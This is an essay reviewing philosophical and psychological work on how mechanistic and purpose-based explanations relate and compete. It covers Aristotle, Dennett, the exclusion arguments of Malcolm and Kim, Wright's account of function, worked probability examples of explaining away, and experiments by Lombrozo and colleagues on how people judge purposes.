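# Competition between mechanistic and purpose-based explanations in everyday reasoning

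## What mechanistic and functional explanations are, and what it means for them to compete

There are two common ways to explain why a newborn fawn has white spots. One is that the fawn's genes, together with conditions in the womb, gave it a spotted coat. The other is that the spots are there to hide the fawn from predators on ground flecked with sunlight. The example comes from *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, by the psychologist Lombrozo and the philosopher Wilkenfeld. The explanation about genes is mechanistic, which means it cites parts, processes or proximate causes (the causes closest to the thing being explained). The explanation about hiding is functional, which means it cites a function, purpose or goal. Many writers call functional explanations teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end.

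Biologists routinely give both mechanistic and functional explanations of the same trait. Psychologists have asked whether ordinary people do the same, or whether knowing how a thing works makes them less willing to explain it by its purpose. In this research, explanations compete whenever having one makes people believe, endorse, or use the other less. Compatibility is the judgment that both explanations of the same thing can be true and worth giving.

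A mechanistic explanation of why an alarm clock beeps is that a circuit closes between a power source and a buzzer, while a functional explanation is that it beeps to wake its owner. The purpose leaves the mechanism open, since a spring and a bell would work as well. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld illustrate this with William James's 1890 comparison between Romeo and iron filings. Filings drawn to a magnet press against any barrier in the way, but Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet, changing his path to reach the same end. A purpose also provides a standard for judging success. A clock that stays silent in the morning has failed to serve its purpose, but the facts about its circuit don't by themselves establish a failure. The standard also depends on a point of view, since good camouflage is good for the fawn but not for the mountain lion.

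Functional explanations seem to run backwards in time, because they explain a present fact by something that happens later, if it happens at all. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, in *Causal Explanation*, describe a solution that treats the purpose as shorthand for earlier causes. When someone makes a detour to a café to get coffee, the intention to get coffee comes first and causes the detour. The fawn intended nothing, but spots persisted in the population partly because they hid earlier fawns. The philosopher Larry Wright generalized the point into a condition now known as consequence etiology, which says that the thing exists because it has the effect called its function. On this reading, both kinds of explanation are claims about causes, which is why evidence for one can bear on the other. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists of mechanism hope to include purposes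 and intentions in a broadly causal account, but the attempt remains contested.

### Aristotle, Dennett and Keil

Aristotle held that "why?" can have four kinds of answer, known in English as the four causes. Two of them, the efficient cause (the source of a change) and the final cause (that for the sake of which something happens), are the ancestors of mechanistic and functional explanation, respectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* recounts how Aristotle defended final causes against an opponent who thinks matter and efficient causes are enough. The opponent argues that rain falls because warm air rises, cools and turns to water, and that it does not fall for the sake of the corn, even if the corn grows as a result. In the same way, front teeth may come up sharp and molars broad through material processes alone, and suit the animal only by coincidence.

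Aristotle replied that teeth regularly come up this way, and that coincidence cannot explain a regularity. He concluded that they grow as they do for biting and chewing. He also included the material processes in his explanation, as things that must happen if the animal is to have such teeth. His account therefore does not require a choice between material processes and purpose. His argument is an inference to the best available explanation, not a proof, and Darwin later explained the same regularity differently. *Teleological Notions in Biology*, in the same encyclopedia, notes that Darwin's own contemporaries disagreed about whether natural selection had removed purpose from biology or revived it.

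In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) recast the old distinction as a choice of strategy, using the example of a chess player trying to predict a computer's next move. The player can take the physical stance, which means working out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, but this would be hopeless in practice. The design stance is easier. The player assumes that every part works as designed and follows the program's instructions to the next move, ignoring the machine's physical makeup. If the program is too complicated for that, the player can take the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as rational, crediting it with goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information about the board, and working out the best move available to it.

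The physical stance yields mechanistic explanations. The design and intentional stances yield functional ones, the first by citing a part's job and the second by citing a player's goal. Predictions from the design stance go wrong when something breaks, and only the physical stance can foresee a breakdown. Predictions from the intentional stance also go wrong when the program is poor. Dennett thought a person could switch among the stances "at will" without inconsistency, taking the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. His argument concerns coherence and does not settle the psychological question of whether people who have just looked inside the machine still think about its goals as readily as before.

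Frank Keil, a psychologist who works on children's thinking, introduced a similar idea to his field, which he called "modes of construal". A mode of construal is a general way of framing an explanation that treats certain relations and properties as central. It is less detailed than a theory of physics or biology, though a person needs some such theory to apply it well. Keil argued that even young children have a mechanical mode and a functional one. *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* retells one of his examples. Plants and emeralds are both green, and one could say of both that they consist of tiny green parts. One could also say that being green helps there to be more of them, which is reasonable for plants, since chlorophyll makes photosynthesis possible, but not for emeralds.

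### Kinds of mechanism and kinds of purpose

A mechanistic explanation can describe how something works or how it came to be, and the two kinds of answer have little in common. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021), in *What is a 'mechanism'?*, contrast a ticking clock with the Grand Canyon. The clock ticks because a motor inside it turns a gear, which moves the hands. This is a constitutive mechanism, meaning the parts and interactions by which something works now. The Grand Canyon exists because a river wore away the rock over a long time. This is an etiological mechanism, meaning the chain of events by which something came to be. Some things have both. Human memory for past events has a constitutive mechanism in the working parts that encode and store those events, and an etiological one in the brain development and interactions with parents through which a child acquires the ability. Joo and colleagues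 point out that parts of animals have two etiological mechanisms, because one can trace a part from embryo to adult or through the evolution of the species.

These mechanisms relate to purpose in different ways. The wiring of an alarm clock doesn't show whether anyone meant the clock to wake sleepers, but a full history of the clock would, because it would include anyone who had that aim. For the fawn, the relevant history is evolution by natural selection, which is what makes the camouflage explanation true. A psychologist who tells people a mechanism and then asks about purpose may therefore get different answers depending on which mechanism it was.

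Purposes also come in different kinds. An alarm clock has the purpose its designer gave it. The fawn's spots have a biological function, which most philosophers of biology now explain without appealing to a designer or a mind. A professor who gives a surprise quiz to find out what the students have learned has a goal of her own. A thing can also be useful without that use being its purpose. Noses hold up glasses, but only by accident, so people wouldn't cite this to explain why we have noses.

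One way to tell a designer's purpose from a biological function is to ask who benefits. *Function, Goals and Intention* (Kelemen, 1999), a review of research on children, gives an example from Keil in which the barb on a rose benefits the rose, while the barb on barbed wire benefits someone else. Keil returned to the contrast in his chapter of *Conjunctive Explanations* (Schupbach and Glass, 2023), a book on when several explanations are better than one. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Nicholson, who holds that a machine serves the ends of its maker or user, while an organism acts to maintain its own organization. Keil also reserves the word "teleological" for explanations that involve agents, goals or purposes. He calls the rest "protofunctional", as when someone asks what an eyelid is for without having a designer in mind.

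English does little to distinguish these. "The spots are for hiding" can mean that spots persisted in the population because they hid fawns, or that someone gave the fawn its spots so that it could hide. A listener who understands it the second way also believes in a designer, and an explanation based on genes and selection may well make them doubt that belief. The same explanation gives a listener who hears only a biological function much less reason to change their mind.

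Researchers disagree about how often people take functional explanations to imply a designer, even in childhood. Keil held that functional thinking is basic and independent of reasoning about minds. Kelemen argued that it probably grows out of children's early understanding of people as users and makers of objects, so that children with no better explanation treat natural things as if someone had made them. According to the subtitle of the article on evolution education, the problem with students' explanations is the assumption of design, "not teleology per se".

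### Four meanings of competition

In the strictest sense, two explanations compete when they cannot both be true. Keil's example from physics is the nineteenth-century argument over whether light travels as a wave in an ether or as particles in a vacuum. By contrast, a car model may sell well both because it seldom breaks down and because it looks good, and these explanations add to each other. Biologists have long worried that functional and mechanistic explanations conflict the way the theories of light do. Among the reasons the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed for this worry are that purposes seem to require a special life-force, or a future that acts on the present. Functional explanations would contradict mechanistic ones if they required either of these, but they require neither if they are read as shorthand for earlier causes.

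Keil does find a clash in explanations of why natural diamonds are hard. Strong chemical bonds hold their atoms in a rigid crystal, and it is jarring to add that the diamonds were designed to be hard so that people could wear them without scratching them. The same two explanations fit together well for synthetic diamonds. Since the bonds are alike in both cases, the clash comes from the further belief that nobody designed natural diamonds.

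Researchers can test for this kind of competition by asking people whether both explanations can be true. They have to present the two together, because people can hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing, and neither belief weakens the other until someone compares them. Keil observes that college-educated adults often explain winter by saying that the earth is then farther from the sun, even though they know that it is summer in Australia when it is winter in North America.

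Competition can also mean that one explanation makes the other less probable. Suppose a door slams and you think your neighbor shut it to keep out the noise. Then you feel a strong draft in the corridor. The neighbor may still have shut the door, since the two explanations don't contradict each other, but you now have less reason to think so. This is called explaining away. Some philosophers accept that explanations can compete in this way while remaining logically consistent. Leah Henderson, in a chapter that Schupbach and Glass summarize, replies that competitors which look consistent at one level always correspond to mutually exclusive alternatives at another. Whichever view is right, experimenters can measure the drop in judged probability by asking how likely a functional explanation is to be true and comparing the answers of people who know a mechanism with those of people who do not.

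Most rating experiments ask the less definite question of how good, satisfying or acceptable an explanation is. Here competition means that people rate one explanation lower after hearing the other, though they may not believe it any less. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva describe a case from the psychologist Denis Hilton, in which a watch breaks because a hammer hit it. When people learned that the blow was part of a routine test at a watch factory, they thought the hammer explanation was worse and less relevant, but still likely to be true. The same could happen to a functional explanation. Someone who believes that all real explanation is causal and mechanical might agree that the fawn's spots hide it, but still feel that the full causal story leaves nothing for the camouflage to explain. Speeded judgments also measure acceptance, but people must accept or reject statements quickly, and the competing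 explanation is usually whatever they already know.

Finally, people may offer only one explanation when asked why. Suppose they have read about an invented plant whose speckled pattern comes from a gene and attracts butterflies that help pollinate it. "Why does it have a speckled pattern?" invites either answer or both. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld discuss research that used such a question and left it ambiguous on purpose. A person who mentions only the gene may doubt that the butterflies matter, or may just as easily accept that they do but take the question to be about genes. Researchers who code free explanations, including explanations of human behavior, count what people mention, and these counts alone can't distinguish the two cases. Other studies have tried to distinguish them by examining how people understand the question.

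Generalization tasks test how people use the explanations they give. The experimenter adds a fact about the first plant, for instance that its speckles are high in contrast, and asks whether the same is true of a new plant that has the same gene, or of one that attracts the same butterflies. If people who explained the pattern by its function rely less on the shared gene, the two explanations have competed in how people use them, even if those people would call both true.

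## When a known mechanism is a good reason to doubt a purpose

Whether learning a mechanism is a good reason to doubt a purpose depends on how the two are connected. Philosophers have argued about this connection mostly with examples of human action, in which the purpose is the agent's own, such as fetching a hat, and the mechanism is in the agent's brain and muscles.

### The exclusion argument

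Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagined a finished science of the nervous system that could explain and predict every movement of the human body except those that outside forces produce. Its laws would link states of the nerves to movements and would never mention desires, intentions or goals. Now suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder because he wants it back. The imagined science explains his climb too. Malcolm argued that the two explanations collide:

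1. The state of the man's nervous system was sufficient for his movements up the ladder.
2. So he would have moved in exactly the same way even if he had not wanted his hat.
3. A desire causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it.
4. So the desire did not cause the climb, and it is false that he climbed because he wanted his hat.

Malcolm thought that a complete science of the nerves would refute a man's claim that he moved his own hand. He compared this to a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism opens the door. If turning the knob had no effect on the mechanism, the man did not open the door, even if he believes he did.

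Some of Malcolm's contemporaries saw no conflict, because they thought that purposes explain actions, nerves explain movements, and the two vocabularies have no bearing on each other. Malcolm agreed that the concepts differ, but replied that the explanations still conflict when people offer both for the same climb.

Malcolm also held that wanting and doing are connected by the meanings of the words. If a man wants his hat, believes he must climb to get it, and nothing stands in his way, then he climbs. If he stays on the ground, he didn't really want the hat. No experiment could refute this principle, so neuroscience could at most show that it applies to nobody, because nobody wants anything. Malcolm thought nobody could consistently assert this conclusion, since asserting is itself an intentional act. Sayre-McCord (1989) notes in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes* that the same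 connection has led to the more drastic thesis that reasons don't cause actions at all. If so, a reason and a nerve impulse could hardly be rival causes.

Malcolm admitted at the end that he had not proved mechanistic and purpose-based explanations incompatible. He added that when he and others think of nerves as producing sounds, the sounds tend to stop seeming like speech. He left open whether a misleading picture caused this.

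Jaegwon Kim (1989) generalized the argument in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion*, proposing that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. If the nerves completely explain the climb, the man's reasons cannot also explain it completely and independently.

Kim chose to explain "complete" and "independent" with examples rather than define them. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, concludes from these examples that a complete cause has to mean a sufficient one. A complete cause could also mean the full set of factors that contributed to an event, but an event can by definition have only one such set, so the rule would be trivially true and would exclude nothing that anyone believes.

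*Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (Moore, 2016) describes two ideas behind the rule. One is simplicity, meaning that if one explanation is enough, a second is unnecessary. The other, which Kim called explanatory realism, is that a causal explanation is correct only if the cause it cites really is a cause of the event. A limit on how many sufficient causes an event can have therefore limits how many explanations it can have.

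Some events seem to have two sufficient causes. Faulty wiring and lightning may each be enough to start the same fire, and two assassins may each fire a fatal shot. Kim was willing to exempt such cases from exclusion, but he found it very odd to suppose that every human action has two sufficient causes. He also thought exclusion follows from an ordinary understanding of causes, but *Experiments on causal exclusion* (Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, 2021) found little support for it among lay people.

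### Goldman's reply and what Kim made of it

The philosopher Alvin Goldman answered Malcolm in 1969. He accepted that, leaving aside cases like the two assassins, a desire can cause a movement only if it is necessary for the movement. But he denied that the desire is unnecessary whenever the state of the nerves is sufficient. Suppose that, by a law of nature, the man's desire and the state of his nerves always occur together. Then without the desire his nerves would have been in a different state and he might not have climbed, so the desire was necessary for the climb even though the state of his nerves was sufficient for it.

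The comparison with the door fails here. The hidden mechanism would have opened the door whether or not the man touched the knob, but nothing in Malcolm's description of the nervous system implies that it would have been in the same state if the man had not cared about his hat.

Malcolm had considered and rejected some ways of tying desires to nerves. He argued that if a desire is a brain state, it must be possible to discover that the desire is located in the brain, which he thought made no sense. He also argued that if a desire is only a side effect of a brain state and causes nothing, then people's actions match their intentions only by accident, and people might always do the opposite of what they intend. The first objection is weaker than the second, because scientists often discover that two descriptions fit one thing without first finding a location for each.

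Kim agreed with Goldman that both explanations can survive, but he thought that a lawful pairing of the desire and the brain state left too much unexplained. If each is sufficient, it is unclear why the climb doesn't have two separate causes, like the fire, and if they always occur together, it is unclear why they aren't two parts of a single cause. A desire could also hardly move an arm directly, so it must work through the brain. Kim concluded that either the desire and the brain state are the same thing or one depends on the other. In both cases the explanations are not independent, so his rule does not exclude the desire.

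According to Moore, Kim later came to think that a mental cause has no effect of its own if it merely depends on a sufficient physical cause. Moore proposes treating explanations the same way. If changes in the connections between neurons completely explain sleep, tiredness is not needed to explain it, even if tiredness depends on those changes. Moore uses this rule against philosophers who reduce the mind to the brain, and concludes that mental explanations remain necessary only if the mind does not reduce to the brain.

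The dispute is still open. In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) presents it as a choice of which of four claims to give up: that mental properties are distinct from the physical properties that necessitate them, that every event has a complete physical explanation, that mental properties explain some events, and that a complete explanation of one kind rules out an explanation of the other kind. But even Moore's rule is about whether a full account needs the purpose, and it gives no reason to think the purpose is less likely to be real. Someone who studies an alarm clock's circuit and then denies that the clock beeps to wake its owner would need a different argument.

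### Wright's condition

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that an effect is a thing's function if the thing is there because it has that effect, and the effect results from the thing being there. The first condition makes it easier to see what an argument from a mechanism against a purpose would have to show. Hearts make a thumping noise that is useful to doctors, but animals do not have hearts because hearts thump, so thumping is not a function of the heart.

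An account of how hearts evolved could support the claim that they are for pumping blood, by showing that animals whose hearts pumped better left more offspring. It could also undermine a claim about purpose. Someone who believes that hearts thump to inform doctors should give up that belief after learning that the noise is a by-product of pumping and would occur even if doctors had never existed.

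Other accounts of function leave less room for conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes two. Ernest Nagel held that saying the heart's function is to circulate blood means that, in animals built like vertebrates, blood circulates only if there is a heart. Critics, including Wright, replied that an artificial heart can pump blood too. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins abandoned the assumption, which he said almost all earlier work shared, that a function explains why a part is there. He held that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, as the heart contributes pumping to circulation.

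A function in Cummins's sense can't compete with the mechanism, because it is part of a description of how the mechanism works. But a piece of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve also has a function in this sense, because it contributes to what the pipe does, and few people would say it is there for that. When someone asks why a plant has a pattern or why a mountain exists, a functional answer is usually meant to explain why the pattern or mountain is there. Wright's account fits that question better, and on his account a mechanism can be evidence against a purpose.

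### Two cases with numbers

In the early 1970s the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people give a cause less weight in producing an effect if other plausible causes are also present. He called this the discounting principle. For example, a teacher who hears praise from a student will take it less seriously if the student is about to ask for a higher grade. Kelley was describing how people think, and whether they are right to discount a cause depends on the probabilities.

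Whether evidence for one cause counts against another also depends on how the causes are related. The philosopher Harman imagined a detective, Dan, investigating Albert's death. Albert may have died because he was strangled, he was poisoned, his heart stopped, or his brain got no oxygen. Dan would normally treat strangling and poisoning as competitors, so evidence for one counts against the other. But strangling kills by depriving the brain of oxygen, so learning that Albert's brain got no oxygen gives Dan no reason to rule out strangling and may give him a reason to suspect it.

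The same contrast applies to purposes. Suppose a bare strip of earth runs across a field. The farmer may have cleared it as a firebreak, which is a purpose; call this G. Or tractors on their way to the barn may have worn the grass away, which would make the strip a by-product; call this M. Suppose that G and M are independent, that each has a probability of 0.3, that either alone is enough to produce the strip, and that nothing else could. The probability of a bare strip is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Whenever G is true there is a strip, so seeing one raises the probability of G to

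P(G | strip) = 0.3 / 0.51 ≈ 0.59.

Now a neighbor reports that tractors did wear the grass away. The strip would be there whether or not the farmer wanted a firebreak, so it is no longer evidence about what the farmer wanted. The probability of G goes back to 0.30. This is called explaining away, and it is a sound reason to doubt the purpose.

The probability falls only to where it started, because the tractors are not evidence that the farmer didn't want a firebreak. A purpose with strong independent support should therefore lose very little. If G had a probability of 0.9 before anyone saw the strip, the strip would have raised it to 0.97 and the tractors would have brought it back to 0.90.

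In the second case, someone finds a closed box that beeps at seven every morning. G is now the hypothesis that its maker meant it to wake someone, again with a probability of 0.3. M is the hypothesis that the box contains a timer wired to a buzzer and set for seven. A maker who wanted to wake someone would probably use such a timer, so P(M | G) = 0.9. Boxes made for other reasons sometimes contain one, so P(M | not G) = 0.2. The maker's purpose affects the beeping only through the timer. With the timer, the box is certain to beep at seven, and without it there is a 0.1 chance that something else makes it do so.

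If G is true, the probability of the beeping is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. If G is false, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Hearing the beep therefore gives

P(G | beep) = (0.3 × 0.91) / (0.3 × 0.91 + 0.7 × 0.28) ≈ 0.58.

The finder opens the box and sees the timer. Once the timer is known, the beeping adds nothing, and

P(G | beep, timer) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66.

Learning the mechanism has made the purpose more probable. An empty space where the timer should have been would have been bad news for the purpose, as the probabilities of G at each stage show:

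| | At the start | After the effect | After also finding the mechanism | After finding that the mechanism is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firebreak, with tractors as a separate source | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Waking someone, with the timer as the means | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The timer is enough to cause the beeping, as Malcolm's nerves were enough to cause the climb and the tractors are enough to cause the bare strip. Sufficiency therefore can't be what makes a mechanism count against a purpose. A known mechanism is a good reason to doubt a purpose when it is a rival source of the effect, but not when it is the means by which the purpose is achieved.

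The rise from 0.58 to 0.66 is small because the beeping had already raised the probability of a timer to about 0.87. Someone who was already sure that the box had a timer would learn nothing about its purpose by opening it. So hearing how a familiar machine or organ works often shouldn't change our beliefs about its purpose.

Real cases are harder to sort. "The plant has its pattern because of a gene" could describe how the pattern came to serve its purpose, if the gene spread because the pattern attracted butterflies. It could also be part of a rival explanation, if the gene spread because it protected the roots and the pattern was a side effect. A reader who suspects the second has some reason to doubt that the pattern is there to attract butterflies. An experimenter would need to know how the reader understood the gene's role before calling the reader irrational.

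Discounting also assumes that one cause would have been enough. Kelley distinguished such cases from those in which an effect needs several causes together. Winning a marathon, for example, needs both talent and training, so a win is evidence of both, and learning that the winner trained is no reason to doubt their talent.

### Can explanations compete if both could be true?

A farmer could want a firebreak exactly where the tractors run, so both explanations of the strip could be true. Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, argue that consistent hypotheses like these can compete to different degrees, either directly or indirectly through a body of evidence. The firebreak and tractor explanations compete only indirectly, because neither affected the probability of the other until someone saw the strip.

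One of their examples is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Some scientists blame the impact of an asteroid or comet, while others blame the impact together with massive volcanic eruptions. Scientists treat these hypotheses as rivals, even though the combined one seems to include the simpler one. This is awkward for inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting the best available explanation, because philosophers often describe it as a choice among mutually exclusive alternatives. Peter Lipton limited the practice to competing explanations and thought that nobody needs to choose among compatible ones. Schupbach (2019) objects that this limit excludes too much of the reasoning that inference to the best explanation was supposed to describe.

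Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, defends the traditional view that competing hypotheses can't both be true. She draws each hypothesis as a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The simpler diagram has one arrow to the extinction, from the impact, and the other adds a second arrow from the volcanoes. If the strength of the second arrow is set to zero, both diagrams predict the same data, so the simpler hypothesis can look like a special case of the other. But Henderson takes the diagrams to be claims about what kinds of process are at work. Since only one of them allows volcanoes to contribute, they can't both be right.

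Comparing hypotheses in this way also favors the simpler one when it can account for the data on its own. A diagram with more arrows has more parameters to adjust, and many of their possible values will fit the data badly. Those poor fits count against the diagram when a statistician averages over all the values. The more complicated diagram may still do better if the simpler one can't account for the data.

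Bengt Autzen raised an objection using curves instead of extinctions. If one hypothesis says that the data lie on a straight line and another that they lie on a parabola whose bend may be zero, the first does entail the second. Henderson answers that the hypotheses should be read as claims about which processes are possible, so the straight-line hypothesis rules out the process that could produce a bend. Her answer works if scientists do mean their models this way. In *Jonah Schupbach and David Glass's Conjunctive Explanations*, a review of the book containing Henderson's chapter, Weinberger (2024) thinks Henderson's analogy between statistical and causal models raises foundational questions and hopes others will pursue them.

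The dispute does not change how far belief in a purpose should fall. The field can be described by three possibilities that do exclude each other: firebreak only, tractors only, or both. After someone sees the strip, their probabilities for these are about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. After the neighbor's report, the probability of "tractors only" is 0.70 and that of "both" is 0.30, so the probability that the farmer wanted a firebreak is still 0.30. A person who rejects the purpose at this point is choosing "tractors only" over "both", and need not think that the two explanations contradict each other.

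### Goals in systems that are mechanistic throughout

Even when a mechanism is no evidence against a goal, it may make the goal seem not worth mentioning. One reply is that goals and mechanisms capture different regularities. *Mechanism and purpose*, a defense of natural teleology, says that a mechanistic explanation relies on a stable relation between a mechanism and its effect, while a teleological explanation relies on a stable relation between a goal and the means to it. For example, the man on the ladder would have used a pole if he had found one, and an account of his nerves during the climb leaves this out. On this view, each explanation is complete, neither can replace the other without loss, and Kim's rule is false. But Kim excluded only explanations that are independent of each other. An explanation can be irreplaceable and still depend on the mechanism, so the argument does not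 clearly refute him.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, give a more practical answer for biology, where some researchers now describe cells and tissues as agents with agendas. They separate whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether explaining it by goals is useful. To test whether something is a candidate, they imagine moving it to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could sustain itself and reproduce. Most organisms pass, as do many single cells and whole bee colonies. A gene fails because it gets copied only if it is in the right place within the cell's machinery. An organ usually fails too, because a surgeon would have to reconnect it.

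A goal explanation can help even with something that fails the test. Bourrat and Barron point out that such explanations are shorter than step-by-step ones, take less computation, and can suggest hypotheses about how a thing works. They can also omit critical details and lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Knowing more of the mechanism makes those omissions easier to spot, but the goal explanation is still shorter.

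In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that explaining behavior by wants and thoughts is justified when it brings together cases that no single mechanism covers, and that brevity alone is not enough. One could say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will make it so, and therefore closes the switch, but the switch mechanism already covers every case that this explanation does. Bennett sees evidence for his view in how people react when they learn that a simple mechanism produces seemingly clever behavior: "Oh, so that's all it was!"

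If Bennett is right, a mechanism can be a good reason to stop attributing a goal to the thing itself, even though the mechanism is not a competing cause of the effect, provided it is simple enough to account for everything the goal was supposed to explain. For example, finding the switch in a thermostat is a reason to stop saying that the thermostat wants a warm room, but it is no reason to doubt that someone installed it to keep the room warm.

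## Rating experiments on objects and living things

In *When functions and causes compete* (2010), the psychologist Daniel Heussen asked whether Kelley's discounting principle still holds when one of the two explanations is a function. He points out in the abstract, available on PhilArchive, that psychologists had tested the principle only on pairs of causes, although people often explain a property by what it does, as when they say that humans have eyebrows to keep sweat out of their eyes. According to short summaries of the study, people gave a functional explanation less weight when a mechanistic one was present, but only for artifacts (things that people make). These summaries don't show how large the drop was or whether anyone came to doubt the purpose.

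This is puzzling because one would least expect it with artifacts. An artifact's mechanism is usually the means to its purpose, like the timer in the beeping box, and finding the means is no reason to doubt the purpose. People also think of purposes more readily for artifacts than for natural things. Heussen and Hampton, in *Ways of Explaining Properties* (2008), asked ten people to complete 45 sentences such as "Mugs have a handle because…". For artifacts, 46 percent of the answers gave a purpose and 8 percent a cause. For natural kinds such as flamingos and mushrooms, the figures were 22 and 15 percent. Many of the remaining answers linked one property to another, as in "emeralds are expensive because they are rare".

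### What has to have happened for a purpose to count

In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey (2006) tested whether Wright's condition describes how people judge purposes. They wrote short stories in which someone changes a thing and the change turns out to be useful. In one story, Sally owns a canyon park where tourists prefer to picnic in the large caves because they echo. In the first version, she enlarges all the caves to produce louder echoes. In the second, she enlarges the smaller caves because she sees that large ones are popular, but she doesn't realize that the echoes are the attraction. In the third, she enlarges the caves by accident while making them safer. Wright's condition holds in the first two versions, because Sally would have left the caves alone if large caves did not echo, but it fails in the third, where she enlarges them by accident.

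Thirty-six Harvard undergraduates read stories like these about caves, satellite dishes, cats' ears and other things. They then judged several answers to a question such as "Why are Sally's caves large?" One answer gave the purpose ("Because larger caves produce audible echoes") and another gave the mechanism ("Because Sally enlarged them"). The students said whether each answer was true and addressed the question, and if so, rated how satisfying it was from 1 to 7. They could accept as many answers as they liked.

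When Sally wanted echoes, 86 percent of participants accepted the purpose-based explanation, compared with 50 percent when she only followed what was popular and 17 percent when she enlarged the caves by accident. These results did not differ significantly between stories about artifacts, body parts and things like caves. Nearly everyone accepted the mechanistic explanation in every version, and everyone did when the maker had the purpose in mind, including those who also accepted the purpose-based explanation.

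The 50 percent fits poorly with Wright's account, because his condition is met in that version. Perhaps half the students had missed the role of the echoes. To check, Lombrozo and Carey gave 32 students two stories of the same kind. In one, Fred, a genetic engineer, breeds gophers that eat weeds. Gophers with pointy claws sell best because the claws damage weed roots, but Fred knows only that they sell best, and he decides to give all his gophers pointy claws. In 81 percent of answers across the two stories, students agreed that the maker would probably have decided otherwise if the feature had not been useful in this way, but they accepted the use as an explanation in only 53 percent. Even among those who rejected this functional explanation, 70 percent agreed with the causal claim behind it, that the use had made the difference.

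Lombrozo and Carey thought a familiar pattern was missing. People know that makers act on their goals, but few expect a breeder to follow sales without asking why. So the researchers tried stories about lemurs whose large eyes help them catch bugs in dim light. In one version anthropologists had bred the lemurs for large eyes, and in the other the eyes had evolved by natural selection. Both processes are familiar, but only the first involves anyone's intention. Students accepted the purpose-based explanation at high rates in both versions.

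They also told two similar stories about Fred before the one about claws, to make his odd way of doing business look regular. Acceptance of the purpose rose from 58 to 81 percent. Repeating accident stories did not raise acceptance, so hearing about functions several times was not enough. In a last experiment, 36 students judged one story of this kind and then rated how plausible a similar one was. Those who had accepted the purpose in the first story gave the second an average rating of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.5 among those who had not.

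| How the feature came about | Accepted the purpose (%) | Accepted the mechanism (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maker wanted the effect | 86 | 100 |
| Maker followed popularity | 50 | 92 |
| Accident | 17 | 97 |
| Breeding by anthropologists | 78 | 67 |
| Natural selection | 94 | 94 |
| Maker followed popularity, one story | 58 | 75 |
| Maker followed popularity, after two similar stories | 81 | 97 |

If accepting a mechanism made people reject purposes, high figures for mechanisms should go with low figures for purposes. Only the accidents show this pattern, and there the purpose really had played no part. The extra stories about Fred raised both figures. With natural selection, 17 of 18 students accepted the purpose and 17 accepted the mechanism, so at least 16 accepted both. Fewer students accepted the mechanism when anthropologists had done the breeding. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that the mechanism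 offered, that lemurs with bigger eyes had more offspring, sounded awkward because it left out the anthropologists, so the drop need not mean that the intention displaced the mechanism.

These students therefore treated Wright's condition as close to necessary, but not sufficient, for accepting a purpose-based explanation. The function must have helped bring about the feature, and in a way that fits a pattern. Lombrozo and Carey suggest this is because explanations are useful for dealing with future cases. People explain a forest fire by the campfire and not by the oxygen, though the fire needed both, because a campfire will make the difference next time. Citing a purpose is useful in the same way when the process behind it is likely to recur.

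The experiments are less informative about discounting. Every student saw the mechanism next to the purpose, so without a group that judged the purpose alone, we can't tell whether the mechanism lowered acceptance of the purpose from, say, 95 percent to 86. The satisfaction ratings may reflect the reverse effect, in which the purpose makes the mechanism less satisfying. Students rated the mechanism at 6.1 when the change was an accident and at 5.3 when the maker wanted the effect, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Lombrozo and Carey presume that the mechanism was rated higher after an accident because no purpose competed with it. However, the answer in those stories was also more informative, since it included the detail that Sally had enlarged the caves *accidentally*.

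### Judging a purpose by how well it fits

People seldom know the history of the things around them, but they still judge what those things are for. In *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) propose that people base these judgments on how well a thing's form fits its supposed function. The aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar, has a long, thin middle finger that it uses to pull grubs out of logs. According to a local legend, it uses the finger to kill sleeping people by cutting a blood vessel. The finger suits both uses, which may be part of why both explanations seem believable.

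If people can judge a purpose by fit alone, they should care less about the details of the mechanism when they are given a function. To test this, Liquin and Lombrozo asked 201 adults to each rate one explanation of a trait in an invented animal, such as the large paws of "yugrens". All the explanations mentioned natural selection, some in more detail than others. Half also gave a function, for example that large paws are better for balancing on rocky ground. People found the more detailed explanations more satisfying when no function was given, but the detail made no significant difference when there was one.

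Explanations with a function already had an average rating close to 6 out of 7, so detail could not raise it much. A second experiment avoided this problem by having 178 adults compare two explanations, one more detailed than the other, on a scale from −3 to 3. Adding a function to both explanations weakened the preference for the detailed one by 1.8 points. Adding another sentence about evolution instead had no significant effect. Saying only that the trait "serves an important function", without naming the function, weakened the preference by 1.1 points.

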